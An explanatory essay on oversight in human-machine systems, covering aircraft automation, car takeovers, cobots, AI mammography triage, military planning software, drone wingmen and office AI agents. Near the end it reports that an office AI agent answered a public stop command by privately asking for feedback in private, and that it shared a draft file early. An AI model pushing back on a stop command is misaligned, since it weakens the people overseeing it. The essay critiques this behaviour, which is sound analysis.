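On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off. According to the NTSB, a bird had probably struck it. This crew did set the cutout switches after the second MCAS command. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column, and according to the preliminary Ethiopian findings they could not trim by hand. The recorder showed brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests someone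 had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagreed about this second crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the final Ethiopian report named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB replied that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. Both may be right, since a procedure can be correct and still be too much for a crew handling several alarms in a diving aircraft. The NTSB had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately allow for the effect of many alerts at once.

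### Taking over from a partly automated car

Drivers face the same problem with less training and less time. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation on a scale unrelated to EASA's. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Weiser and colleagues place the greatest risk of over-reliance between these two levels, where drivers may treat a Level 2 car as more capable than it is.

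Takeover times vary widely. Claims Journal (2017) described an experiment in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take control at random moments. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and longer if they had been doing something else. Nothing dangerous was happening, so the slowest drivers might have been quicker in an emergency. A more recent British report, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, reports that drivers in various studies took 3 to 20 seconds to regain situation awareness.

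At 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour, these times become long distances:

| Time to take over | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (fastest driver in the 2017 experiment) | 57 metres |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres |
| 20 seconds (top of the British report's range) | 600 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest driver in the 2017 experiment) | 771 metres |

After taking control, a driver also needs time to steer or brake before reaching the hazard. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers were safest and most comfortable with about five to six seconds of this spare time. Their preference changed little with the amount of traffic or the difficulty of a memory task. The researchers therefore propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take control and add the spare time. For a driver who needs five seconds, this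 makes at least ten seconds, or 300 metres at a steady 108 km/h. They still want to confirm their results in more varied, real-world driving.

A car can plan a takeover in advance when its map shows a motorway exit. For these planned takeovers, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports better performance when the request comes in stages, particularly among drivers who wait for the final command before reacting. Low-speed traffic jams have had less study. Gaspar (2023) noted that nobody had established how much warning drivers of near-production cars need in traffic jams. Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, that the length of the warning affects the transition.

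A warning of this kind cannot help when a lorry has just overturned around a bend 100 metres ahead. The car would reach it in just over three seconds, before many drivers had taken control. The car therefore has to brake by itself, just as Bainbridge's fastest failures need an automatic response.

### When an override is real

On all three flights, the 737's cutout switches disconnected the motor whenever pilots used them, but only one crew landed. An override is therefore effective only if an ordinary operator can notice the problem, work out what to do, act and regain control of the system before harm occurs.

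Designers can measure how long the steps take if they test under realistic conditions. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond correctly, and asked the FAA to develop better ways to check such assumptions. KNKT added that the test pilots who show that a design complies with the rules usually have exceptional skill and know the aircraft better than airline pilots do. A fair test would use ordinary crews who do not know which fault is coming. Similarly, a car maker would need to test drivers who are looking at their phones.

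The interface can shorten diagnosis by showing the most urgent action instead of listing every symptom, as the NTSB also recommended. An override has to last until the operator cancels it. Each time the pilots trimmed against MCAS, they had only about five seconds before it activated again, so they had to keep correcting the trim while looking for the cause. An operator who disconnects the automation late may be left with an aircraft that is already badly out of trim.

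If testing shows that people cannot act in time, the machine needs a safeguard that does not depend on them. For MCAS, the safeguard could have been to compare readings from the aircraft's two existing sensors.

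## Human-machine collaboration: where is it used, and who checks whom?

Factories where people work beside robots also rely on safeguards that require no action from the worker. The worker directs the job, while sensors and software keep the robot's arm from hurting them even if they are looking away. In breast-cancer screening and military planning, the machine contributes to a judgement that a person makes. Somebody has to check its contribution, and how well they do so depends partly on whether they see it before or after forming their own view.

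### Robots outside cages

For years manufacturers have sold "collaborative robots", or cobots, as arms that can work next to people. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, puts shipments at nearly 150,000 in 2025, citing the research firm Omdia. ISO, the international standards organisation, no longer uses the term. In its *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers finished installations, collaboration is a property of the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the program and the supporting equipment.

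The reason is that the danger depends on the job. An arm that is harmless when it moves a box of tissues may be dangerous when it carries a hot bolt or a blade. A factory therefore can't make a workstation safe just by buying a cobot, and somebody has to assess each installation. John Jakomin, an engineer at the robot company Slip Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that the change was an "overdue correction".

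ISO's meaning of collaboration is also narrower than the everyday one. The standard is about injury, so a worker and a robot doing unrelated jobs in the same space need the same protection as a pair assembling a gearbox, even though only the second pair is collaborating on a task.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the new edition with the one from 2011. The old edition named four ways to protect people near a robot but gave no details for carrying them out. ISO supplied the details in a separate specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of them into the standard itself. The four methods are:

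- **Monitored stop.** The robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding.** The person moves the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch the person, but only gently enough to stay within limits for pressure and force.

For the last method, the standard sets separate limits for contact where the person can move away and contact where they can't, covering 29 regions of the body. An arm that bumps a free hand pushes it aside, but one that traps the hand against a table keeps pressing. The integrator, the company that builds the robot into the workplace, must measure the forces and pressures on the actual installation. Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance will often remain the better choice for faster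 work.

### The protective separation distance

Keeping a distance requires a rule for how much is enough. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 standard makes binding:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The result, S_p, is the distance at which the robot must begin stopping. The table shows the calculation for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, then 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

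| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it | Depends on the sensor |
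| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | Error in the measured position of the robot | Depends on the robot |

The three known terms add up to 0.89 metres, before allowances for intrusion and measurement error. The person's movement accounts for nearly three quarters of that distance, because they keep walking while the machine reacts and brakes. Engineers must assume a speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system doesn't measure the person's speed.

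At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm takes 0.15 seconds and less than 4 centimetres to stop, and the required separation distance falls to 0.49 metres. The specification allows the system to recalculate this distance continuously, so an arm can slow down as someone approaches and keep working for longer before it has to stop.

An error in the inputs can make the calculated distance too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, works through an example for a UR10e, a common industrial arm. It assumes that the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres, and calculates a distance of 0.236 metres before the sensor allowances. But an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which raises the distance to about 0.44 metres. An engineer who copied the published figure would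 leave little more than half the room a person needs. The 2025 standard helps by requiring integrators to document stopping distances and to protect the software's safety settings against unauthorised changes.

Robots get less done when they move cautiously around people. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm picking and placing objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its route. It was slow because the rule limits its speed as if the person were always walking straight at it, even when they are turning away.

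Parma and colleagues instead used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would come while the arm braked. One version of their controller could swerve freely and completed 994 laps, but it strayed far from its path, where it might hit equipment or confuse the worker. The other could slow down and leave its path only within set bounds, which cut the average deviation by 63%. The team also ran both versions on a real arm.

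Delays also arise because most sensors can't tell a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot stops for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed thermal cameras that recognise people by body heat at up to 4 metres, which would let the robot keep a smaller distance from carts. But the robot would also keep that smaller distance from a worker the camera mistook for a cart, which could happen because clothing, helmets and goggles weaken the heat signal.

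In all of these arrangements the machine monitors the worker's position, and the worker doesn't have to watch the machine to stay safe because the integrator has checked its safety in advance. These safeguards protect only against injury. The separation formula doesn't cover errors such as fitting the wrong part, so a person still has to inspect the work.

### Breast-cancer screening and the MASAI trial

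European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång (2023) cites a pooled analysis in which the second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. But double reading takes a lot of time, can increase false alarms, and is hard to sustain in the many countries short of breast radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its latest results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read each examination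 with a lower score, and two read each one with a high score. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University, whose researchers took part.

According to ecancer, earlier results showed that the group with software had 29% more cancers detected at screening, with no increase in false positives, and that reading workload fell by 44%. Those figures didn't measure how many cancers screening had missed, so the 2026 paper counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

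| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the new method was not more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it did. It did not establish a 12% reduction, which is how press coverage, including ecancer's, described the first row. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

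The rise in sensitivity is firmer, but how much it helps patients is uncertain. Going by the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening round would have caught some of them, and early detection may help those women. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women received treatment they didn't need. Two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers were of each kind. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to stay harmless.

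The software and the radiologists check each other here, though unequally. A mark on the image can alert a radiologist to something they overlooked. If the software gives a low score to an examination that contains a cancer, the woman loses her second human reader, and the remaining one may look less carefully because of the score. On average the gains at least made up for such losses. MASAI introduced the triage and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed or how well the triage would work in a clinic that didn't use the marks.

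Radiologists still make the diagnosis, but the software determines how much attention they give each woman. This gives the software a form of authority that would not show up in a count of who signs the reports.

### Choosing among machine-made battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, DASH 3, held in Las Vegas, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on software that proposes courses of action, according to an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service. A course of action is a sequence of moves that carries out a commander's intent. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own needs for refuelling, reconnaissance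 and the suppression of air defences.

Ohlund reported that the software produced plans in under a minute and up to 90% faster than people, who typically took around 19 minutes. In the best system, 97% of the plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

The comparison sets the best machine against typical people, which favors the machine. The result also depends on how the judges defined a viable plan. Software has an obvious advantage in working out fuel, timing and routes, but less of one in predicting what an enemy will do. Weather was mostly missing because the simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

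The larger gap is that both figures describe people and machines working separately. Officers using such software would choose one of its plans or rework it, and DVIDS gives no score for that. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something to build on. She started out sceptical and came to trust the software more, but that doesn't show she would have caught a bad plan. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), so the operators may have had little chance to practise catching any.

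Even when 97% of the best system's plans are sound, checking them is a lot of work. If the system offers ten plans and each has an independent 3% chance of being flawed, there is about a one in four chance that at least one is. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan properly, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, about as long as people needed to write their own. The officer saves time only by checking fewer plans or checking them less thoroughly.

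The Air Force calls this teaming, and one Canadian participant spoke of "machine teammates". As DVIDS describes it, the software generates proposals, a person makes the final decision, and they don't pass tasks back and forth, which makes this collaboration rather than teaming. The label matters because a commander who expects a teammate may also expect it to warn an officer who makes a bad choice, and none of the DASH 3 results concern warnings.

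Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, would call this augmentation, in which information flows from the machine to a person who decides. They reserve "collaboration" for a longer exchange in which each round builds on the last. For example, an officer might reject a plan because a tanker aircraft is unavailable, receive a revised plan, and then question its timing. This gives the officer a reason to engage with the details, but it uses some of the time the software saved.

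### Who looks first

A second check is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. Both would miss about 4 of the same cancers if their misses were unrelated, but the same 20 if the radiologist always followed the program. Real cases fall in between, since some tumours are hard for either to detect.

Experiments show that people checking a machine's suggestions are easily swayed by them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about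 45%.

Designers can arrange the two judgements in several ways, and each lets through a different kind of error:

| Arrangement | What happens | Error most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads first | The person records a judgement, then sees the machine's and may revise | The person's own mistake, if they dismiss a correct prompt |
| Separate second reading | Two readers judge the case independently, and someone settles disagreements | A case that both find hard |
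| Machine output shown from the start | The person reads the case with the machine's marks or suggestion in view | The machine's mistake, if the person follows it |
| Choosing among options | The machine proposes, the person selects | A flaw that all the options share, or a better option that isn't there |

Of the guards against automation bias, reading first, in which people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, has the most direct evidence. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings took no longer and were less likely to agree with it. This was true whether the tool was right or wrong, so they avoided some errors but also ignored some good advice. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion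 when they disagreed with the tool.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports a similar result. Their experiment with 199 people compared AI advice that came with an explanation to designs that made people think before they could rely on the advice, such as asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them least. This is a practical problem because staff tend to look for ways around steps they dislike.

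More recent evidence from language models is less clear-cut. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases. Those who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, probably because the model was usually right and scored 90% alone. When advice is that good, following it does little harm on average, so an average score is a poor way to detect automation bias. A fair test of any arrangement has to include enough cases in which the machine is wrong.

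There is less direct evidence about choosing among options, but the research that Irons and colleagues review gives reason for caution. Automating information gathering tends to improve people's situation awareness, while automating the decision tends to reduce it. People who take an active part in a decision also recover better when the automation fails. Irons and colleagues add that errors become harder to spot as a task grows more complex, and planning a multi-aircraft battle is among the most complex of these tasks.

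Reading first would slow the Air Force down, because an officer who drafts a full plan before seeing the software's proposals loses the 19 minutes the software was meant to save. It would be quicker for the officer to write down beforehand only the conditions a valid plan must meet, such as how much fuel to keep in reserve, which airfields are open and which losses the commander will not accept. The officer could then reject any plan that fails one of these conditions, however convincing it looks. DASH 3 didn't try this, but a later experiment could easily test it by slipping flawed plans into the list and counting how many the officers catch.

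## Human-machine teaming: where is it used, and who holds authority?

The US Air Force called DASH 3 teaming although no task passed between human and machine, and others use the word as loosely. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) urged the US defence department to extend the term to software with no physical form. One of their examples is Project Maven, which picks out objects in surveillance imagery so that analysts know where to look. The analysts decide what the objects mean, so this is collaboration, as when a radiologist works with scan-reading software.

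Researchers also use the term "teaming" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming. Nearly half of this research paired one person with one program, and the person started every exchange.

The four tests for a team are stricter. Here is how five systems do on them:

| System | Shared goal | Mutual dependence | Machine's initiative | Tasks change hands |
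|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software pilot in a three-person drone crew (experiments) | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Collaborative combat aircraft, the US Air Force's drone wingmen | Within the pilot's orders | Yes | In carrying out orders | Not in any public test |
| Auto GCAS, which stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground | Yes, a single one | No | Yes | No, it only intervenes |
| AI agent in an office team's chat | In part | Slight | A great deal | Yes |
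| AI agent writing code with an engineer | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the coding agent comes close to passing all four. The others are still worth studying because each divides authority between person and machine differently.

### How a person intervenes in a team

A person can intervene at four points in the work of a machine teammate such as the flood-rescue drone that chooses its own search areas and proposes swapping tasks.

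Before launch, the operator sets goals and limits. The drone must look for survivors east of the river, stay below 100 metres, avoid the hospital's helicopter pad and return when its battery falls to a quarter. These limits still hold if the radio link fails, and are then the operator's only control. They cover only what the operator thought of and what the drone can measure. The drone can check its height, but to follow an instruction not to frighten people on rooftops, it would have to recognise fright.

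During the search, the operator gives the drone short orders. "Search the school first" takes two seconds to say and leaves the route, height and search pattern to the drone. With a joystick, the operator would control all of these and have no time for anything else. The drone may, however, carry out a short order differently from how the operator meant it. It might search the main building and leave out the sports hall across the road, and the operator would not know without checking.

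The third form is reassigning tasks. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish reassignment controlled by the person from reassignment controlled by the machine. People don't always divide the work well, and an overloaded operator may be too busy to hand anything over. A machine can prompt the person to take a task, or take one over itself when the person is managing badly. Stowers and colleagues warn that taking over threatens human agency and needs great care.

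Whoever starts the handover, both sides must know who has the task afterwards. Airline pilots announce a handover of the controls and confirm it aloud. The handover must also include the state of the work. On Lion Air flight 610, the captain gave the first officer the controls without mentioning how much he had been trimming. If the drone hands over the mapping of passable streets, it should also report which streets it has not yet checked.

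Finally, the operator can take authority back by ordering the drone to hover or by flying it by hand. As with an airliner, this works only if the operator notices the problem and has time to act. Teaming makes this harder, because the operator may have spent the last ten minutes judging heat signals and paid no attention to the flying.

### What the machine owes in return

An operator who is not watching depends on the machine to report what matters. Stowers and colleagues describe a good machine partner as reliable, open to direction, and able to communicate its intentions and recognise what its teammates are doing and intend.

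The operator can object to an action only if the machine announces it early enough. If the drone reports that it will leave for the north bank in thirty seconds, the operator can stop it, but a log entry afterwards only explains where it went. Constant announcements would distract the operator, though, and Stowers and colleagues count avoiding unnecessary messages as part of good coordination. The drone should therefore report mainly what would surprise the operator, which requires some model of what the operator knows and expects.

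A machine can be good at a task without having such a model. Stowers and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The networks did worse in a later match alongside human teammates, apparently because they had trained only with each other.

The machine also has to warn the person when it nears the limits of its competence, early enough for them to respond, as a car must when it issues a takeover request.

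A machine can easily detect a low battery, but it may not detect when a task is beyond its limits. Software that mistakes a tarpaulin for a person may do so with high confidence, and then it has no basis for a warning. Designers can look for indirect signs of trouble, such as two sensors that disagree or an image much darker than any in the training data. These signs will reveal some errors but not others, so a lack of warnings is weak evidence that the system is working correctly.

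### A software pilot in a drone crew

The best-known experiments on machine teammates predate today's language models. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University and her colleagues studied crews of three who flew a simulated reconnaissance drone to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route and knew the height and speed limits at each point. The pilot flew the drone, and the photographer needed it at a suitable height and speed to take a good picture.

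Nobody could finish a target alone. The navigator had to pass on the limits, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height within them, and the photographer had to tell the others when the picture was good so that the drone could move on.

Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Cooke and Christopher Myers reported the main comparison in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018). They ran thirty crews, ten of each kind, which differed only in the pilot:

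- **Software.** The pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking.
- **Novice.** The pilot was a person as new to the task as the other two.
- **Experienced experimenter.** The pilot was a member of the research team who knew the task and how to coordinate it.

The crews with the software pilot matched the all-novice crews on overall mission performance but processed individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experienced pilot generally did best. With only ten crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in overall performance, so it doesn't establish that the software was as good as a novice.

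The crews with the experienced pilot also had novice navigators and photographers, so one member who coordinates well may improve the work of everyone else. Some of their advantage must also have come from better flying, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. In a related 2017 paper, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the software pilot asked for and volunteered less information than all-human crews. Crews that volunteered more tended to have better situation awareness.

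Authority in these crews depended on role. The navigator set limits, the pilot chose a height within them, and no one could take over another's job. The software was therefore indispensable to its crew but could neither hand over a task nor accept one, so it fails the fourth test. It also showed little initiative, seldom offering information when a crewmate needed it.

The program had a limited command of language. A current language model would understand almost anything the crew typed, but it wouldn't necessarily volunteer the right information at the right time.

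### The drone wingman

A fighter pilot with a drone wingman is the standard example of human-machine teaming. Nurkin and Siegel describe a pilot who controls the tasks of a handful of fairly cheap drones, which fly ahead to scout, jam, attack or draw fire. The US Air Force calls its version collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and has two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

An F-22 pilot teamed with a drone gives it orders but does not steer it. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a rehearsal in which an older drone, the MQ-20, stood in for a newer one. The F-22 pilot told it to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A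 CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad instructions to a single aircraft, whose software worked out how to follow them.

Two kinds of software share that work. Shield AI (2026), which makes one of the programs in use, calls them platform autonomy and mission autonomy. Platform autonomy keeps the jet stable and airworthy, much like an ordinary autopilot. Mission autonomy makes the tactical decisions, and it is the part that would make the drone a teammate, if anything does. When ordered to patrol, for example, it might choose when to turn and how to face an approaching aircraft.

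Weapons are the exception to this freedom. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In it, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

How consistent the two statements are depends on the parameters the pilot sets. If the pilot selects one enemy aircraft and the drone fires when that aircraft comes within range, a person has decided on that shot. If the pilot could authorise the drone to fire at anything hostile in a given area, the drone would choose the targets, and the human decision would come long before the shot. The Air Force's promise rules out the second arrangement on any natural reading, but the release doesn't specify what a pilot may define. Rules on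 the use of force are also relevant to what a pilot may define.

In a live-fire test over the Mojave Desert, the YFQ-44A fired at a digital target, so the test checked the aircraft, the missile and the data link. It could not show whether pilot and drone would tell friend from enemy in a confused fight.

On public evidence, this is collaboration. The pilot and drone depend on each other, since the pilot needs the drone's reach and the drone needs the pilot's permission to fire. The drone takes initiative in how it carries out an order, but no public account describes it proposing a different order or asking the pilot to take over a task. A drone that suggested a better approach, or reported that it could no longer track its target and asked the pilot to do so, would be much closer to a teammate.

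The software may reach that point, but it is the least settled part of the programme. In June the Air Force ordered the first production aircraft and awarded contracts for mission autonomy (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Yet on 28 September Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, was still "getting close" to narrowing down the suppliers, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

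The official announcement of the October flight did not even name the supplier, as The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test* pointed out. Shield AI later said that its Hivemind software had carried out the pilot's orders. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* also reports the company's account of a separate test in which several of the drones flew in formation and used joint tactics.

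The choice of program matters to pilots because two programs may carry out the same order differently. A pilot who has learned what one program does when told to defend an area would have to relearn this after a change of supplier, even though the aircraft would look the same.

The U.S. Air Force has at least begun testing with ordinary crews, the kind of testing Indonesian investigators wanted after the first 737 MAX crash. In *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's commander described an exercise in which operational airmen controlled the prototypes on every sortie, without engineers or test pilots.

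*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its* (Rogoway, 2026) reported on 30 November that the YFQ-42A had fired its first missile, nearly six months after its rival. Shephard Media listed the 2026 Emerald Flag exercise among the programme's next milestones. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. It has not yet shown publicly how much of the drones' behaviour one pilot can follow while flying a fighter.

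### A machine that takes control from the pilot

So far the person has held authority and lent some of it to the machine. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, reverses this for a few seconds. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 because pilots kept flying working aircraft into the ground, some after losing consciousness in hard turns and others after losing track of their height or attitude.

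The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started immediately, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. It intervenes only when any further delay would bring the path too close to the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and gives control back.

Asking the pilot for permission would defeat the system's purpose. An aircraft diving at 50 degrees and 300 metres a second loses about 230 metres of height every second, so the system would need another 1,150 metres to wait five seconds for an answer, and an unconscious pilot would never answer.

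The system still warns the pilot with two chevrons on the head-up display, which move together as the time to act runs out, so an alert pilot can pull up first. The pilot can also cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick.

The system's engineers required it first to do no harm, then not to get in the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. That order explains why it acts so late. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them out of low-level attacks.

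In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dived at over 600 knots while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up, and the student came round and flew home. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots, and later counts are higher.

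Those numbers are strong because the system is designed to activate only moments before a crash becomes unavoidable. F-16s can still crash, however. For instance, the system relies on its terrain map, so it can't prevent a collision with another aircraft.

Like Auto GCAS on the F-16, MCAS on the 737 MAX moved the aircraft's nose without the pilots' approval, but the Lion Air crews did not know MCAS existed and it kept overriding their corrections. F-16 pilots know about Auto GCAS, can tell when it is about to act, and regain control within seconds.

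It is also unusually easy to determine when Auto GCAS should take control. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system never has to override the pilot's goal, and it can calculate the danger from height, speed and terrain. Few machines that might overrule people have both advantages. Software that overruled a doctor's prescription, for example, would often have to act without knowing what the doctor knew about the patient.

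Auto GCAS has authority, but it is not a teammate, because it works without input from the pilot and the pilot cannot give it any other task. It intervenes in the pilot's work, just as a pilot intervenes when taking over from an autopilot.

### Agents in the team chat

Companies now sell AI agents as "teammates" for offices. Qadri and colleagues studied one such agent, which worked in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. It could file bugs, schedule meetings and summarise discussions, and it often did so unprompted. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The researchers all work for Google, and some of them built the agent, but those who conducted the interviews had no part in its development.

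Every form of intervention was available, but each had problems. Team administrators limited which folders the agent could read and whom it could message privately, but one participant received private messages and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The agent also had access to a poster that its author was not ready to show, and it posted the link when a colleague asked how the poster was going. The access rules worked as designed, but they had no setting for files the agent could read but not yet share.

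The agent was harder to direct because too many people gave it instructions. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Unlike a cockpit, where one person is in command, these team chats had nothing to settle whose instruction counted when two people wanted different things.

Tasks moved in both directions between the agent and its colleagues, sometimes without anyone wanting them to. The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although fixing them was not an executive's job. When it reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, but the agent was not helping. The same failure occurs in a handover when neither pilot is sure who has the controls.

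Taking authority back proved hardest. One participant told the agent to respond less and it agreed, but she could not tell whether its memory had changed, or where. In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a public channel to stop talking. The agent replied privately that it would prefer such feedback in private. This impressed a colleague, but it is a worrying response to a stop command, the most basic control a person has over an agent. When the agent made a chain of edits to a shared document, the software offered no clean way to isolate and undo them.

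The agent also found a design document that a technical lead had overlooked for a month, and it found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. Acting without being asked led to these successes, but it also led to documents that nobody opened and a morning of false corrections that interrupted a group of developers.

Several participants concluded that an agent should earn its autonomy as a new employee does. One team limited the agent to low-stakes jobs in the team's own chat, where people could correct mistakes. This is a sensible start, but another participant noticed that an agent's skills don't go together as an employee's do. The agent could debug brilliantly but didn't know not to interrupt a friendly debate, which a person with that skill usually knows. Success at easy tasks is therefore a poorer guide to what an agent can safely do next than it would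 be for a person.

The study interviewed 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, about a single agent designed to take initiative. It doesn't measure whether teams got more done, but it is good evidence of how things go wrong, and the failures bear on the test of a shared goal. A colleague who shared the team's goal would have seen that an informal brainstorm did not need a document. The agent followed a pattern that often helps, regardless of whether it helped in that case. Since most of the teams could also have managed without the agent, it was a teammate mainly in name.

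Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "teammate" as names for an agent. They think "tool" hides how much the agent does by itself, and "teammate" implies that it can bear responsibility as a person does. They prefer to call the agent a new kind of non-human actor in the organisation, for which somebody must be clearly accountable. The four tests don't require a teammate to be a person, so passing them wouldn't settle whether an agent can bear responsibility.

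### Coding agents

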